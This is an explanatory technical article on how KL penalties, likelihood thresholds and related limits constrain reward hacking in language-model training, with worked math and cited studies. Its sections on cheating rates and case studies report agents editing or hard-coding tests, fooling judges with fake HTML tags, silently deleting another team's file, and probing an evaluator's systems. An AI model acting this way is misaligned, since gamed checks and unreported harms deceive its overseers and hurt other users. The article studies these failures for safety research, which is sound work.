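# KL Penalties, Likelihood Thresholds, Typical Sets and Quantile Selection as Limits on Reward Exploitation

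## Optimizing a flawed reward near a base model

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict human writing, then usually train it further to produce outputs that earn a high score, called the reward, from an automatic judge. Because the judge is imperfect, training hard enough for reward can produce bad outputs that score well. A common safeguard is to keep the trained model close to the base model, which is the model before reward training. (Papers also call it the "reference model", "prior" or "SFT policy", where SFT is supervised fine-tuning on example answers.) KL penalties, chi-squared penalties, quantile selection, likelihood thresholds and typical sets define "close" in five ways, and they permit different behaviour.

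### From token probabilities to output probabilities

A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and the software draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole output. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens,

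$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, which is the model under training seen as a probability distribution over outputs.

A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01. A 200-token reply whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has probability about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. Every long output, good or bad, has a tiny probability, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on training language models, gives the usual code, which sums the tokens' log-probabilities under the trained model and subtracts the same sum under the base model.

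In reward training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring answers more probable at the expense of the others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes the idealized result as a reweighting of the base model that multiplies each output's base probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The paper treats best-of-N sampling the same way. In that method, the model's weights stay fixed, and the system draws N answers from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N means more optimization pressure, which is stronger selection for reward relative to plain sampling from the base model.

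In this view, reward training only changes how often the model produces outputs that the base model could already produce, including outputs so rare that nobody would ever have seen them.

### Proxy reward, true reward and exploits

The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the true reward is the goal that the designers wanted the score to stand for. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. An exploit is an output with high proxy reward and low true reward, and reward exploitation is optimization toward such outputs. Most papers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

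Flattery is the standard example from language. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score such answers higher. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Under best-of-N sampling, a larger N increased agreement with the false belief on those prompts and reduced it on prompts where the correcting answers scored higher.

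Length is harder to classify as an exploit, because a longer answer is sometimes a better one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that part of the link between length and reward reflects real content, with reward levelling off beyond roughly 100 tokens. The exploit is therefore padding rather than length itself. The same paper cites a finding that length and flattery exploits lie close together inside a reward model, and that a policy trained to exploit only one of them also did more of the other. This suggests that it may be difficult to fix a reward model one bias at a time.

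The exploit is easier to see with coding agents, which are models that act through tools, for instance by editing files and running commands. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) places an agent in a folder containing a solution template, a list of test cases, and a script that runs the solution against the cases, all of which the agent can edit. It can write a program that solves the problem, write one that looks up the expected answers in the test file, or change the script so that everything passes. All three earn full proxy reward, but only the first earns true reward. To distinguish real solutions from exploits, *EvilGenie* holds back up to ten of the original test cases and does not tell the agent that they exist.

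*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the same idea by subtracting an agent's score on a second set of tests from its score on the visible ones. A large gap means the agent worked on the visible tests at the expense of the software. Some agents stored the visible tests in a lookup table and skipped the implementation. The second set of tests is also a proxy, but the agent had no chance to optimize against it.

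### How often current agents exploit their rewards

These behaviors also occur in recent, capable models. On December 1, 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. It includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in the same month, in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

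In one test case, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The deletion freed the space, so it satisfied the proxy.

Each rate is quite uncertain (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but not nearly enough to explain a spread from under 1% to over 60%. The tracker measures finished products, whose developers use many methods at once, so the rates can't be used to isolate the effect of limiting how far a model moves from its base model. Capability doesn't explain the rates in any simple way either. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests at least some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable.

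Lambert considers rewards that a program can verify, such as passing tests, much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models. His lecture documents several recent recipes for training agents that drop the KL penalty altogether. The cheating rates are a reason for some caution. A test suite is harder to exploit than a reward model as long as the agent cannot alter it, but agents often can.

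### Why closeness might help

The argument for staying near the base model is that the proxy was chosen or trained using similar behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that designers choose a proxy because it seems to capture the goal over some familiar range of behaviour. In its traffic simulator example, average vehicle speed is a proxy for short commutes, and higher speeds do go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. Learned rewards also depend on familiar behaviour, because people rate outputs sampled from a particular model, usually the base model or one near it, and the reward model is fitted to those ratings. Far from those samples, it has no ratings to fit. The paper therefore defines reward hacking in terms of a correlation between proxy and true reward that holds for the base policy and breaks down under optimization.

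A second advantage of staying close to the base model is that developers don't need to list possible exploits in advance. According to Rogero, a reward model that OpenAI built to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models trained on it began to mention them often. A limit on distance from the base model would discourage this drift even if no one had foreseen it.

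The argument has a gap because the base model's ordinary outputs include bad ones, such as answers that politely endorse a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues show that reward training amplifies a behaviour when it is overrepresented among the base model's high-scoring outputs, and that the effect nearly vanishes when the base model almost always, or almost never, behaves that way. Staying close to the base model therefore protects best against exploits that the base model rarely produces, and can only slow the increase of common ones.

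### The probability ratio

All comparisons with the base model start from one quantity, the probability ratio: the policy's probability of an output divided by the base model's probability of it,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means training left the output as frequent as before, and a ratio of 100 means the policy produces it 100 times as often. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. If training makes each token of a 100-token answer 5% more probable, the ratio for the whole answer is $1.05^{100}$, or about 130.

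An example with invented numbers shows how the ratio can help with safety. Suppose that a base model faced with a bug repairs the program in 20% of its attempts, edits the tests in 1%, and fails in 79%. The proxy reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise, so a policy that always edits the tests and one that always repairs the program both earn a perfect score. But always editing the tests makes those outputs 100 times as frequent on average, while always repairing the program makes repairs only 5 times as frequent. The policy that earns a perfect score and departs least from the base model drops the failures and scales up everything that passes by the same factor, about 4.8. This policy repairs the program 95% of the time and edits the tests 5% of the time.

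If the bug is much harder, so that the base model repairs it in 0.01% of attempts but still edits the tests in 1%, the same gentle rescaling produces a policy that edits the tests 99% of the time. Staying close to the base model favours whichever high-scoring behaviour the base model already produces most often, and on a hard enough task that is the exploit.

The extreme version of this case has occurred in real evaluations. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tasks so that no honest solution could pass, and found that leading models frequently cheated. AISI once created such a task through a configuration error, and the model under test ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

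The ratio also depends on the prompt, because both of its probabilities do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran experiments in which agents shared a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. These agents were finished models, but base models also continue patterns in their prompts. A base model would probably also assign a higher probability to a cheat that is already on the record, and any limit measured against the base model would then restrain that cheat less.

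### Limits on distributions and limits on single outputs

KL penalties, chi-squared penalties and quantile selection restrict how far the policy's distribution can move from the base model's, while likelihood thresholds and typical sets restrict which individual outputs the policy may produce.

A KL penalty subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's, taken over the policy's outputs. A chi-squared penalty uses the average of the ratio itself, minus one, so a few outputs with enormous ratios increase the penalty far more. Quantile selection samples at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of the base model's outputs, so no output can become more than $1/q$ times as frequent as it was under the base model.

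A likelihood threshold allows only outputs, or only tokens, whose base-model probability exceeds a set value. A typical set contains the outputs whose surprise per token (the negative log-probability divided by the length) is close to the base model's average. It therefore excludes outputs that are much less probable than usual, and also those that are much more probable, which matters because the most probable text is often repetitive or empty.

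Likelihood thresholds and KL penalties fail in different cases. A threshold of $10^{-30}$ allows a flattering answer with a base probability of $10^{-20}$, which is high for anything longer than a sentence or two, even if the policy gives that answer every time. The probability ratio is then $10^{20}$, and the KL penalty counts its full logarithm, 46. A different policy might behave exactly like the base model except that, once in many thousands of runs, it writes something the base model would practically never write. The threshold blocks that output, but the KL penalty is very small because it is an average over all runs, and the other runs contribute almost nothing to it.

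## The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}\right].$$

Here $r(y)$ is the proxy reward of output $y$, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ is the average over the policy's outputs, and the formula omits the prompt for brevity. Developers choose the coefficient $\beta$, which is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. Lambert traces such penalties to dialogue agents in 2017, before they became a standard part of RLHF.

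### The best policy under the penalty

Lambert, in *Regularization*, a textbook chapter, derives the policy that maximizes $J$ in a few lines. Both terms of $J$ are averages over the policy's outputs, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This is almost a KL divergence, except that the denominators don't add up to 1 over all outputs. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, gives a proper distribution:

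$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, the base probability of each output multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalized. *Terminal-RSI* (2026), a paper on agents that work in a computer terminal, states that $Z$ must be finite, a condition that heavy-tailed rewards can violate.

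In this example, which uses invented numbers, a user states a mistaken belief and the base model has three possible replies. The proxy gives its highest score to the reply that endorses the mistake.

| Reply | Proxy reward | Base model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the mistake | 1 | 60% | 77.9% | 28.8% |
| Avoids the question | 0 | 39% | 18.6% | 0.1% |
| Endorses the mistake | 2 | 1% | 3.5% | 71.1% |

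With $\beta = 1$ the weights are $0.60 \times e^1$, $0.39 \times e^0$ and $0.01 \times e^2$, and dividing each by their sum, 2.09, gives the fourth column. The penalty works well here, since corrections become more common, evasions become less common and the exploit stays rare. With $\beta = 0.2$ the exponents are five times as large, and the exploit becomes the most common of the three. Average proxy reward rises from 0.62 under the base model to 0.85 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.71 at $\beta = 0.2$, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.11 and then 2.81 nats.

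The KL penalty is larger for rarer exploits, but it grows slowly with rarity. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) proves that a policy confined to a set of outputs with total reference probability $p$ has a KL divergence of at least $-\log p$. A policy that always produces an exploit with reference probability 1% therefore has a divergence of at least 4.6 nats, and for an exploit with probability one in a million the minimum is 13.8. At $\beta = 0.2$, the minimum penalties are 0.9 and 2.8 units of reward, so the penalty only triples for an exploit 10,000 times as rare.

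### The base model as a prior

The formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence and renormalizes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the base model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. In the example, the prior odds are 60 to 1 in favour of correcting the user over endorsing the mistake. At $\beta = 1$, the reward supplies evidence of strength $e$, about 2.7, for the endorsement, and the odds fall to 22 to 1. At $\beta = 0.2$, the same reward difference supplies evidence of strength $e^5$, about 148, and the odds become 2.5 to 1 in favour of the endorsement.

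Korbak and colleagues use this reading to distinguish two kinds of failure. Developers can specify a bad posterior, or training can fail to reach a good one. The flattering policy at $\beta = 0.2$ is the first kind. A perfect optimizer would produce it, because the proxy supplied false evidence and the small $\beta$ gave that evidence too much weight.

They also explain why language models need the penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse, and cite signs of it, such as repetition and lost fluency, in tasks from translation to code generation. They argue that the problem would remain even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because keeping a range of outputs does not raise the average reward.

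This last claim is open to dispute. If one reply is the best, a model that always gives it is arguably working as intended, and a developer who wants ten different replies could reward variety directly. Korbak and colleagues grant that this view has some merit in tasks such as translation and summarization. But they argue that a full distribution also contains information about the model's uncertainty, and that combining many samples often works better than using the single most probable output. The argument against collapse is stronger when the reward is flawed, because the model then settles on whichever output the proxy overrates most.

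They acknowledge that the Bayesian reading helps little in choosing settings such as $\beta$. It also doesn't explain the observation that average reward in RLHF rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

### When the penalized optimum still collapses

Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the base model's fluency and diversity. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum and show that it often has only one mode, meaning one kind of output with substantial probability. For any two outputs, $Z$ cancels and leaves

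$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two outputs have the same base probability, a small difference in reward becomes an enormous difference in probability. With $\beta = 0.001$, a value in common use, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one such output about $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. Outputs that earn the same reward keep the probability ratio they had in the base model, whatever the value of $\beta$. A correct answer that the base model rarely gives therefore remains rare compared with an equally rewarded common one.

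If the rarer of two outputs has the higher reward, the two are equally probable at exactly one value of $\beta$. In the example with the mistaken user, that value is $1/\log 60$, or about 0.24. The optimum favours the correction above that value and the exploit below it. Developers don't know this value in advance, because finding it requires knowing which outputs are exploits.

The equal-reward case matters for agents such as the one in the bug-fixing example of section 1, where repairs and edits to the tests earned the same reward. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy passes the tests in about 38% of attempts at $\beta = 1.2$ and 97.5% at $\beta = 0.2$. At both settings, one in 21 passing attempts comes from editing the tests, the same proportion as for the base model. A stronger penalty therefore increases outright failures without changing the proportion of successes that are dishonest.

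*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyzes this case in general. When every output either passes or fails, all policies that always pass earn the same maximum reward, including one that always repeats a single answer. Adding a KL penalty makes the optimal policy unique. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, that policy approaches the base model restricted to passing outputs, with their relative frequencies unchanged.

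That holds only if the policy can represent the ideal distribution, and real networks usually can't do this exactly. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy produces valid outputs 93% of the time and almost matches the ideal proportions. Another produces valid outputs 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. For small enough $\beta$, the second scores higher on the objective, because a small gain in validity outweighs a large loss of variety. Lowering $\beta$ to get closer to the ideal can thus push a real model towards collapse.

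GX-Chen and colleagues observed collapse when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. Across a range of $\beta$ values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model preferred. With equal rewards, the formula alone would keep the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so the training process probably contributed as well.

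Their remedy takes the high-scoring output that is most probable under the base model and adjusts the rewards of the other high-scoring outputs so that all of them become equally probable at the optimum. Many runs on the same task then produced 1 and 2 almost equally often. This is useful when high scores can be trusted but risky otherwise. If both the correction and the endorsement count as high-scoring in the earlier example, each gets about 45% of the probability at $\beta = 1$, whereas the ordinary penalty held the endorsement to 3.5%. The base model's low probability of flattering protected the user, and the adjustment removes that protection.

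### Surprise minus entropy

It is tempting to think of a KL penalty as a preference for text that the base model finds probable. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio shows why that is only half right:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[-\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)]}_{\text{average surprise under the base model}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[-\log \pi(y)]}_{\text{the policy's own entropy}}.$$

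The first term is high when the policy writes text the base model would rarely write, and the second is high when the policy's outputs are varied. A policy can therefore lower its penalty by writing text that is more probable under the base model or by varying its outputs more, but these two changes often conflict.

In the earlier example with three replies, a policy that copies the base model has an average surprise of 0.72 nats and an entropy of 0.72 nats, so its KL divergence is zero. A policy that always corrects the user, which is the most probable reply, has a lower average surprise of 0.51 nats, but its entropy is zero, so its KL divergence is 0.51 nats. With no reward, the KL penalty therefore favors copying the base model, while a penalty on surprise alone favors always correcting the user.

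Penalizing surprise alone still differs from the KL penalty when there is a reward. It means maximizing the average of $r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$, which the policy does best by always producing the output with the highest total. Such a penalty can rule out bizarre exploits, but it brings back the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe. When the reward is weak, it also pushes the policy towards the base model's most probable text.

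The entropy term also has a drawback. Because it rewards variety, the optimal policy keeps some probability on every output the base model can produce, including the bad ones. At $\beta = 1$, the example policy still avoids the question in 18.6% of its replies, although evasive replies receive no reward.

### What happened to true reward as KL grew

The theory describes the best policy for the proxy, but not how much true reward that policy earns. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on this question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized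 GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $a$ and $b$ for fitted constants, the curves were

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The constant $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ the damage from over-optimization. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, so a smaller $b$ moves the peak further from the initial policy. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence.

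The researchers then added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning and varied its strength. Every run followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, and a stronger penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on it. They compare the effect to stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalized runs reached a higher proxy reward, as expected in theory, but showed no measurable gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be sensitive to their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

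Early stopping is still useful because it can end a run before true reward passes its peak. But to choose $\beta$ well, a developer must know roughly where that peak is, which requires measuring true reward.

KL divergence also turned out to be a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-N sampling for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without adding exploitation, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal.

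The reinforcement-learning curve also fits results outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments instead of the gold score. The same formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but didn't remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

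### Estimating and setting the penalty

Computing the KL divergence of a large model exactly is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible output. Training software instead estimates it from outputs sampled from the policy. It can do this token by token because the token-level divergences along the sampled outputs add up, on average, to the divergence between the distributions over whole outputs.

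*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) examines two common estimators of the KL divergence. K1 is $-\log \rho$ and K3 is $\rho - 1 - \log \rho$, where $\rho$ is the base model's probability of a token divided by the policy's. Both have the right average, and K3 fluctuates less. But training needs the divergence's gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, and an estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the weights alters both the estimate for a given output and how often the policy writes that output. Subtracting the estimate from the reward accounts only for the change in how often the output is written, while adding it to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes directly) accounts only for the change in the estimate.

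| Estimator | Where the software puts it | Gradient | Training on one's own fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

Using K1 in the loss adds noise without pulling the policy towards the base model, because the gradient of K1 averages to zero. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt, made K3 in the loss popular. Training with K3 is stable, but its gradient is that of a different penalty, which averages over the base model's choice of each token instead of the policy's.

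In experiments training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss on every comparison. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training task. The phrase "a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$" may therefore refer to any of several objectives, and the formula for the optimum applies to only some of them.

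The first paper to apply RLHF to language models used an adaptive $\beta$, which Lambert describes as a feedback controller. The researchers chose a target KL divergence, and the software adjusted $\beta$ by at most 2% per update, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same divergence, which made them easier to compare. Most developers who keep the penalty now use a small fixed value. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) uses 0.1 for almost all its applications and 0.01 for algorithm engineering.

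A third option is to start with a penalty and phase it out. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, first trained a Gemma 4 model without a penalty. The policy's entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy soon levelled off. A small penalty early in training slowed the fall in entropy, and accuracy kept improving well past the point where it had levelled off before. Here the penalty mainly kept the model trying different approaches.

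### Dropping the penalty and moving the reference

*GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large model for coding and agent work, removes the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. *Tmax* (2026), an open recipe for terminal agents, sets $\beta$ to zero in its final version. Lambert, who worked on it, reports that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered reward.

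The penalty's drawbacks are clearest when a program checks the answer. A model learning to solve long problems may need to write in ways the base model rarely does, and the penalty lowers its score for doing so.

Even without a penalty, training mostly reinforces things the model already does, so the policy doesn't change at random. Lambert's *Regularization* cites work showing that, among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones with a low KL divergence from the starting model. That divergence also predicted how much of its earlier skills the model forgot, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. This tendency protects less against exploits that the base model already produces.

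Recipes without a KL penalty usually limit how far each update can move the policy from the recent version that generated the training samples. *GLM-5* uses clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28%, or lower it by more than 20%, relative to that version. It also ignores tokens whose probabilities differ by more than a factor of two between the sampling software and the training software. Long agent runs make such mismatches worse. Lambert reports that instability in *Tmax* didn't appear in runs of fewer than five turns and grew once a run passed ten.

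These limits control how fast the policy changes, but they don't bound its total distance from the base model, because the reference point moves with the policy. For example, ten successive increases of 28% make a token about 12 times as probable.

The reference in a KL penalty can also move. Reference resets periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that the optimum after $i$ rounds is the same as the optimum of a single round with coefficient $\beta / i$, because each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. In the example with the mistaken user, five rounds at $\beta = 1$ give exactly the probabilities in the column for $\beta = 0.2$. The exploit's probability rises from 3.5% after the first round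 to 71% after the fifth, even though no single round permits a large move.

*Beyond the Last Loop* replaces the reference with a teacher extrapolated from the model itself. The formula for the optimum still holds with the teacher in place of the base model, but the penalty now keeps the trained model close to the teacher rather than the base model.

### Penalizing the gradient instead

Ackermann and colleagues consider gradient regularization as an alternative to penalizing distance from the base model. They suggest that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a slight change to the policy would lose much of the score. A reward model or judge that gives very different scores to nearly identical answers is probably wrong about one of them. Gradient regularization steers training towards flatter regions by penalizing the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect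 to the policy's weights. It does not limit how far the policy can move from the base model.

The researchers compared this with a KL penalty on two tasks, using Qwen2.5 models and tuning the strength of each method. In AlpacaFarm, the models follow general instructions and the proxy is a learned reward model. Performance is the share of answers that GPT-4.1 Nano prefers to a reference answer. In GSM8K, the models solve school mathematics problems, and performance is the share solved. The proxy is either a fixed rule that checks the answer and its format, or a small language model that is given the correct answer and grades the response from 1 to 5.

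| Task and proxy | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, fixed rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
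| GSM8K, model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularization did best in every row. With the fixed rule, the KL penalty made no difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by eight percentage points. With the judge, the penalty prevented a collapse in performance. The 1.5B model trained without it ended up solving 1.9% of the problems, far fewer than before training. In the judge experiments, policies fooled the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. These results support developers who drop the penalty when a sound program does the checking, and suggest that dropping it with a learned judge is dangerous.

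Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets on summarizing Reddit posts, with a larger reward model standing in for human raters. Compared with a fixed reference, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%. They raised the win rates of two of the other three models by 8 and 16 points and made almost no difference to the last. Lowering $\beta$ has the same optimum in theory but didn't match these gains, so the path that training takes evidently matters too. The researchers attribute the gains to long training between resets, which they found led the policy into flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate.

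All of these models are small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the mathematical argument for flatness assumes continuous actions, whereas text consists of discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could encourage exploitation if a proxy has peaks that are flat and wrong, though they know of no such proxy. Coding agents may provide an example, because a script that an agent has altered to report success will pass almost any program, regardless of how the agent writes everything else.

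## Why a small KL divergence can still allow exploitation

A KL penalty restrains exploitation only if exploiting policies have a high KL divergence from the base model. Two papers describe how a policy can exploit its reward at a low divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers exploits that score so highly that the policy needs to produce them only once in many thousands of outputs. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers simple behaviour that people would never show, but to which a model trained to imitate people must still give some probability. The first argument depends on how large rewards can get and the second on what the base model has learned, so a fix for one may not help with the other.

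### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if $\Pr(X > t)$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $e^{at}\Pr(X > t)$ grows without limit as $t$ increases, for every $a > 0$. Power-law tails such as $t^{-3}$ are heavy, while the tails of normal and exponential distributions are light.

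Suppose that under the base model the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A policy picks a high threshold $t$, raises the probability of exceeding it to $10/t$, and otherwise copies the base model. With this power law, errors above the threshold average $1.5t$, so they add about $\frac{10}{t} \times 1.5t = 15$ to the average proxy reward, wherever the threshold lies. The KL divergence is approximately the new probability times the logarithm of the probability ratio:

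$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{10}{t} \log \frac{10/t}{t^{-3}} = \frac{10}{t} \log (10\,t^2).$$

As $t$ grows, the factor $10/t$ shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows.

| Threshold $t$ | Base probability | Policy's probability | Gain in proxy reward | KL (nats) | KL if the tail were $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 | 10.0 |
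| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

The last column shows the same recipe applied to an exponential tail to gain 10 units of reward. The logarithm now grows in proportion to $t$ and cancels the shrinking probability, so moving the threshold outwards does not reduce the KL divergence. Gaining 10 units under that tail requires a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

The gain can be much larger than 15 units: raising the probability to $1000/t$ at $t = 10^8$ gains 1,500 units with a KL divergence of about 0.0004 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that for any heavy-tailed distribution of rewards, any target average and any KL limit above zero, some other distribution stays within the limit and has an average above the target. For a light-tailed distribution, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the KL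 divergence does.

A further theorem extends this result to language models. The proof uses the facts that choosing a token appends it to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. A model can therefore, in principle, make every text that scores above $t$ more frequent by the same factor without changing the relative frequencies of all other texts. With a heavy-tailed reward, the sum $Z$ from the formula for the optimal policy is infinite for every $\beta$, so the penalized objective has no maximum.

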